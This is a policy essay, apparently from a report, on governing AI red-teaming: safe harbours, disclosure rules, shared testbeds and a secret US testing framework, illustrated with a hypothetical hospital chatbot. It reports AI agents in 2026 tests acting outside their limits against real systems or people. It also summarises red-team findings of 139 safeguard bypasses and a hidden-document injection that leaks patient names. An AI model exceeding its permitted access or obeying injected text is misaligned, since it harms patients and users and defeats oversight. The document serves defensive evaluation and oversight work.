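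According to a 2026 CyberScoop report, Anthropic's disclosure policy lets researchers do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and asks them to coordinate with the company before publishing. The limit on testing suits a login fault but not a systematic flaw, because showing that a chatbot gets 3% of children's medication doses wrong takes hundreds of questions.

HackerOne's terms are also limited to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, which matters particularly for applications. If the hospital adopted them, it could promise not to sue a researcher who attacks its chatbot, but it could not make that promise on behalf of the foundation model's developer. That developer might notice repeated jailbreaks from the software firm's account and suspend it, cutting off the nurses as well as the researcher. The hospital would need matching promises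 from the software firm and the model's developer before inviting the public to test.

### Misuse under cover of research

The main objection to safe harbours is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would have broken the rules and would not be protected. This answer works well for lawsuits, because a company has time to establish the facts before it sues. It is weaker for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user while the attack is still going on.

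Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for attempted jailbreaks, and 100 of them belong to genuine researchers, who all say they are researchers. If just 5% of the other 9,900 users falsely claim the same, there will be 495 false claims, about five-sixths of the total, and a company that accepted every claim would mostly protect impostors. If a university checked the claims and accepted 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones, it would approve 90 researchers and about 10 impostors.

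Whether ten impostors are too many depends on the subject. They could do little harm by getting a shop's chatbot to be rude, but a great deal by extracting instructions for a biological weapon. The most dangerous topics therefore justify stricter vetting, such as OpenAI's application process for its biology bounty. However, companies might approve only friendly institutions, so Longpre and colleagues want an independent body to help choose the institutions that approve researchers.

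Even a well-meaning researcher who attacks the hospital's live chatbot might see real patients' records or slow the service during a night shift. The hospital could avoid most of this by giving researchers a separate copy with invented patients. Its safe harbour would then cover only testing on that copy and flaws that staff come across in normal use of the live chatbot.

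## Control of results and security of shared facilities

A researcher who finds a dangerous fault in the hospital's test copy of a chatbot will probably tell the hospital. Nine other hospitals may use the same chatbot, and whether they hear about the fault depends on disclosure rules, which should be written before the test begins.

### Six decisions to assign

Suppose the ten hospitals set up a shared testbed. They would have to give someone the power to make each of six decisions.

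| Decision | A possible answer for the ten hospitals | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tests? | A panel of pharmacists, nurses and security specialists, none of whom works for a vendor | Vendors choosing questions that their products can answer |
| Who is admitted? | Any vendor that sells to a hospital, and any tester who meets published criteria | The host favouring friendly firms |
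| Who sees the results? | The vendor and all ten hospitals at once, and the public later | One hospital keeping a bad result from the others |
| When do flaws become public? | After the repair, or after 90 days if the vendor has not finished | A vendor buying silence by never finishing |
| Who can act on a failure? | A named person at each hospital who can switch the chatbot off | Everyone reading the report and nobody doing anything |
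| Who pays? | Every vendor and hospital, by a fixed formula | A large payer threatening to leave over a bad report |

Whoever sets the tests also decides what counts as harm. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, asks who gets to define problematic behaviour and whether red-teaming protects the public or uses it as a resource. The panel in the table is weak in this respect because it includes no patients. Patients might object to staff typing their psychiatric histories into a chatbot at all, an objection that a panel of pharmacists and nurses might never raise.

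### Three rules for results

A host can publish results by default, keep them confidential to the parties, or share them with a regulator.

| Rule | Participation | Repair | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public by default | Vendors with weak products tend to stay away | Embarrassment speeds repairs, but attackers read the same report | Buyers can compare the products that entered |
| Confidential to the parties | Highest, since a bad result costs little | Depends on how hard the deployer pushes | Almost none about any one product |
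| Shared with a regulator | Vendors that fear an investigation stay away | The regulator may be able to order repairs, and can notice the same fault in several products | Depends on what the regulator publishes |

By August 2026, Singapore's Sandbox, which keeps scores private, had attracted far more entrants than NIST's AITE, which publishes every result. This is weak evidence that publishing results deters entrants, because AITE had opened only in July and accepts models rather than applications.

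In a hypothetical market of 20 vendors, ten sell a chatbot with a serious fault. If results are confidential, all 20 enter, and ten vendors learn about their faults while the public learns nothing. If results are public, nine vendors with sound products enter, but only three with faulty ones do. Those three learn about their faults, and buyers see problems in 25% of the tested products, although half of all the products have them. However, seven of the eight vendors that stayed away have a faulty product, so a buyer who knew which vendors had declined could infer that their products were probably faulty. If testing were compulsory, all 20 would enter under any rule, which would remove the best argument for confidentiality.

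The ten hospitals can use different disclosure rules for different faults. A prompt that extracts patients' names is useful to attackers, so the host should keep it secret until the vendor has fixed the fault. A tendency to get children's doses wrong can cause harm without anyone exploiting it. Nurses need to know about it immediately, and secrecy would protect only the vendor's reputation.

### The red-teaming report that nobody published

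In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of ARIA, but unlike the pilot, which used spoiler and recipe tasks, it tested products already made for other purposes. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the targets included Meta's Llama model, a modelling platform from Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence.

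The organisers' account, in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, differs slightly. It refers to an undisclosed US government partner without naming NIST, and describes a team drawn from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. The two teams of red-teamers tried to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's AI 600-1, an official list of generative AI risks and suggested precautions, was useful for planning such attacks.

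The red-teamers reportedly found 139 ways to get around the products' safeguards. Some worked on Llama in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use.

One participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team's report never came out, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025, when the US administration changed. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work was already very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so there is no official explanation, and the political one rests on these accounts. NIST (2025) did publish its ARIA pilot report ten months into the new administration, so officials did not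 withhold everything the programme produced.

Representatives of the companies attended the exercise and could learn about the flaws in their own products, but other firms that had built applications on Llama could not. People using NIST's categories to plan tests also did not see the criticism of those categories, although publishing it would not have helped attackers. In July 2025, the new administration called for the same kind of red-teaming in its AI plan.

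Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that ran the exercise with the government, could have prevented this by insisting in advance on the right to publish after a fixed period if its partner did not. Some agencies would refuse to take part on those terms, but participants would at least know whether the non-profit had the right to publish the results before they gave up two days.

### A secret framework for testing models

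In the second case, the US government withheld the rules of a testing programme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to test how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. A White House official said that the work was finished by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework tests models, not applications, so the hospital's chatbot would not go through it, although its foundation model might.

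The order is public, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. A small group of national security agencies builds a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them early to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a hospital that wanted early access to strengthen its defences could not find out whether it qualified.

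Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public. That argument describes more government control than the word "voluntary" suggests. Companies may feel unable to refuse a government that can make trouble for them in other ways, but outsiders cannot judge how voluntary the framework is without reading it.

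The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the text of the framework, the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal basis for the framework and clearinghouse. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

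The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index of 30 records, 60 pages in all:

| Withheld records | Pages | Official reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberation |
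| A draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on the legal basis | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

In the letter, officials warn that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also say they drew the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, and that no part of any record can be separated out and released. No record in the index is described as terms for joining the clearinghouse. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these reasons.

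The security argument for secrecy is convincing for the benchmark. If developers could see the questions, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might also learn something from them. The argument is much less convincing for the legal basis of the programme or the criteria for trusted partners. Like NIST with AITE, the White House could keep the questions secret but publish the rules, including who makes each decision, how long it may take, and how a company can challenge it.

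### Report, confirm, repair, publish

Both cases concern governments that kept information back indefinitely. Coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, keeps it back for a limited time. Suppose a researcher discovers that a sentence hidden in a document can make the hospital's chatbot reveal patients' names. There are four steps:

1. The researcher privately reports the prompts, outputs, version and settings to the software firm.
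2. The firm confirms the flaw by reproducing it, and works out which layer is at fault.
3. The firm repairs the layer, or asks whoever controls it to do so, and the researcher tries the attack again.
4. The researcher and the firm publish an account of the flaw once the repair is in place or the agreed deadline has passed.

The deadline matters because a firm that could delay publication until it finished the repair would have little reason to finish. But generative AI makes it harder to tell when a repair is complete. If an attack worked in 30 of 100 attempts before the repair and one of 100 after it, the true success rate could still be nearly 5%. The researcher and the firm should therefore agree at the second step how low the success rate must be for the repair to count as complete.

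A fault in the foundation model is harder to deal with, because the software firm cannot repair the model and every other application built on it may have the same flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three remedies for flaws in general-purpose AI: standard flaw reports that are easy to reproduce and sort, disclosure programmes that accept more than security faults and protect the people who report them, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Those affected can include rival developers, because an attack that succeeds against a strong model often works on others too, as Gray Swan's contest showed.

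Telling more people makes it harder to keep the flaw secret until the repair. If each recipient has an independent chance q of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret among n recipients is

(1 − q)^n.

If each party that knows the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it (q = 1%), the chance that it stays secret is 99% when only the developer knows, 60% when 50 hospitals know, and 13% when 200 know. But if only the developer knows, 200 applications stay exposed until the repair is finished, and retraining a model may take weeks.

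The coordinator can reduce this problem by giving different people different information. The developer needs the working attack, but the hospital needs only a precaution, such as temporarily stopping the chatbot from reading outside documents. Hospital staff could probably do this within the hour. A clever attacker who saw the hospital's notice might guess where the flaw lay, but would still have to find it.

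The notice also has to reach the hospital wards. The model's developer knows which software firm holds the account, but may not know which hospitals the firm supplies. If the notice has to pass from developer to firm, from firm to hospital managers, and from managers to the wards, and each passes it on promptly 90% of the time, it reaches the wards promptly only 73% of the time. If a shared testbed records which model each application uses, it can contact every affected hospital directly.

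Nobody has yet clearly settled who must tell whom about an incident. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people on incidents involving "super intelligence", the agency's term for the systems concerned. The bulletin lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

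### The testbed as a target

A testbed that holds information on every hospital's chatbot is an attractive target. It may store unreleased products, login details and real patients' questions. Its list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would show attackers how to attack all its members.

Sharing a host can concentrate the damage from theft without increasing the average. Suppose 50 hospitals each keep their own list of flaws, and thieves have a 2% chance of stealing any one list in a year. On average, one hospital a year loses its list. If one host keeps all 50 lists and has the same 2% chance of a theft, the average is still one hospital a year, but most years have no theft and a single theft exposes all 50. That is worse if the hospitals rely on each other in an emergency, since patients can be sent to a neighbouring hospital only if it is still working. A shared host will also attract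 more capable thieves, though it can afford better security than a small hospital can.

The host can reduce the security risk by storing less. It can test applications on their builders' servers, as ARIA did, use fictional patient data, and delete each working attack once the fix has passed its test. It can also store the list of flaws separately from the names of the affected products.

The application under test can itself be dangerous. In 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents had acted outside the limits of a test, in some cases against real systems or people. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for leading AI developers, reports that the agents in its tests had internet access by mistake. At the UK's AI Security Institute, staff had provided access deliberately to make the test realistic. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests.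 According to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran, and reassessing how it designed them.

These were tests of models' hacking abilities, and the AI Security Institute had switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. A chatbot that only answers questions is far less risky, but the billing office's refund agent could do real damage if someone connected it to the live payment system by mistake.

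*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published on 12 November 2026, covers higher-risk tests of cyber capabilities, in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have weakened its safeguards. The four key actions it sets out would also suit a test of the refund agent.

| Action in the Australian guidance | For the hospital's refund agent |
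|---|---|
| Work out how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access | Ask what would happen if it emailed a real patient |
| Limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke | Give it a login to the mock payment system that expires when the test ends |
| Test the emergency shutdown | Cut the agent off in the middle of a refund, before the main test begins |
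| Fix vulnerabilities and learn from incidents | Tell the other hospitals about near misses |

The guidance also calls for monitoring, human oversight and an incident response plan, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A network with no route to the outside prevents an agent from emailing a patient even if it ignores an instruction to stay inside the test. Isolation makes some tests less realistic, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to measure hacking ability. The drawback is small for the refund agent because the host can imitate the few services the agent needs.

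Developers can also use security as an excuse to keep testers out. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, tries to avoid this by matching each kind of access to its risks and to suitable controls. It proposes a shared framework in which developers, testers and governments adopt common access tiers. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get, but common tiers could still stop a developer from inventing a new security objection for each tester.

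### Four proposals for reform

**Published methods.** A host could publish its procedures, scoring rules and criteria for admission. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to do part of this for the US framework by publishing criteria for trusted partners. A host can publish its rules and still hide the test questions, which addresses the usual objection that vendors will build their products to suit the test. If a vendor knows that pharmacists will check a chatbot's answers on children's doses, but not which drugs they will ask about, it can prepare only by improving those answers.

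**Independent boards.** The NSA's director both sets the standard for the US framework and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, and already have secure facilities and suitable staff. The federation acknowledges that this extra layer would add time and expense. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, so the centres would be much less independent of the government than of the companies. A board for the ten hospitals would raise similar questions about who appoints its members, and it would be of little use without the power to publish over the host's objection.

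Testers who depend on vendors' fees have a reason to please vendors. Stable public funding removes that reason and helps small builders that could not pay for red-teaming themselves. The objections are that taxpayers would be paying for tests that profitable companies ought to buy, and that a government can cut the budget of a testbed whose findings it dislikes. A compulsory levy on vendors and hospitals might avoid both problems. If a testbed costs $2 million a year and one vendor pays 40%, that vendor can threaten to withdraw $800,000. If 200 vendors and hospitals pay $10,000 each, no single payer has much influence, although small firms would find the fee harder to bear than large ones.

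**Government evaluators.** A government body can handle classified information, and a developer may trust it with an unreleased model and permission to switch off the filters. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that working with a public body also makes red-teaming serve the public interest better. The best argument against relying on this is the organisers' own exercise in Arlington, where the government partner had the power to keep the findings from the public. Government evaluators also cannot know every hospital's dosing rules and roster software. They are best suited to testing foundation models for dangerous abilities, where secrecy is sometimes necessary. The hospitals can test their own applications, and they should write a publication date into the agreement before anyone sees the results.
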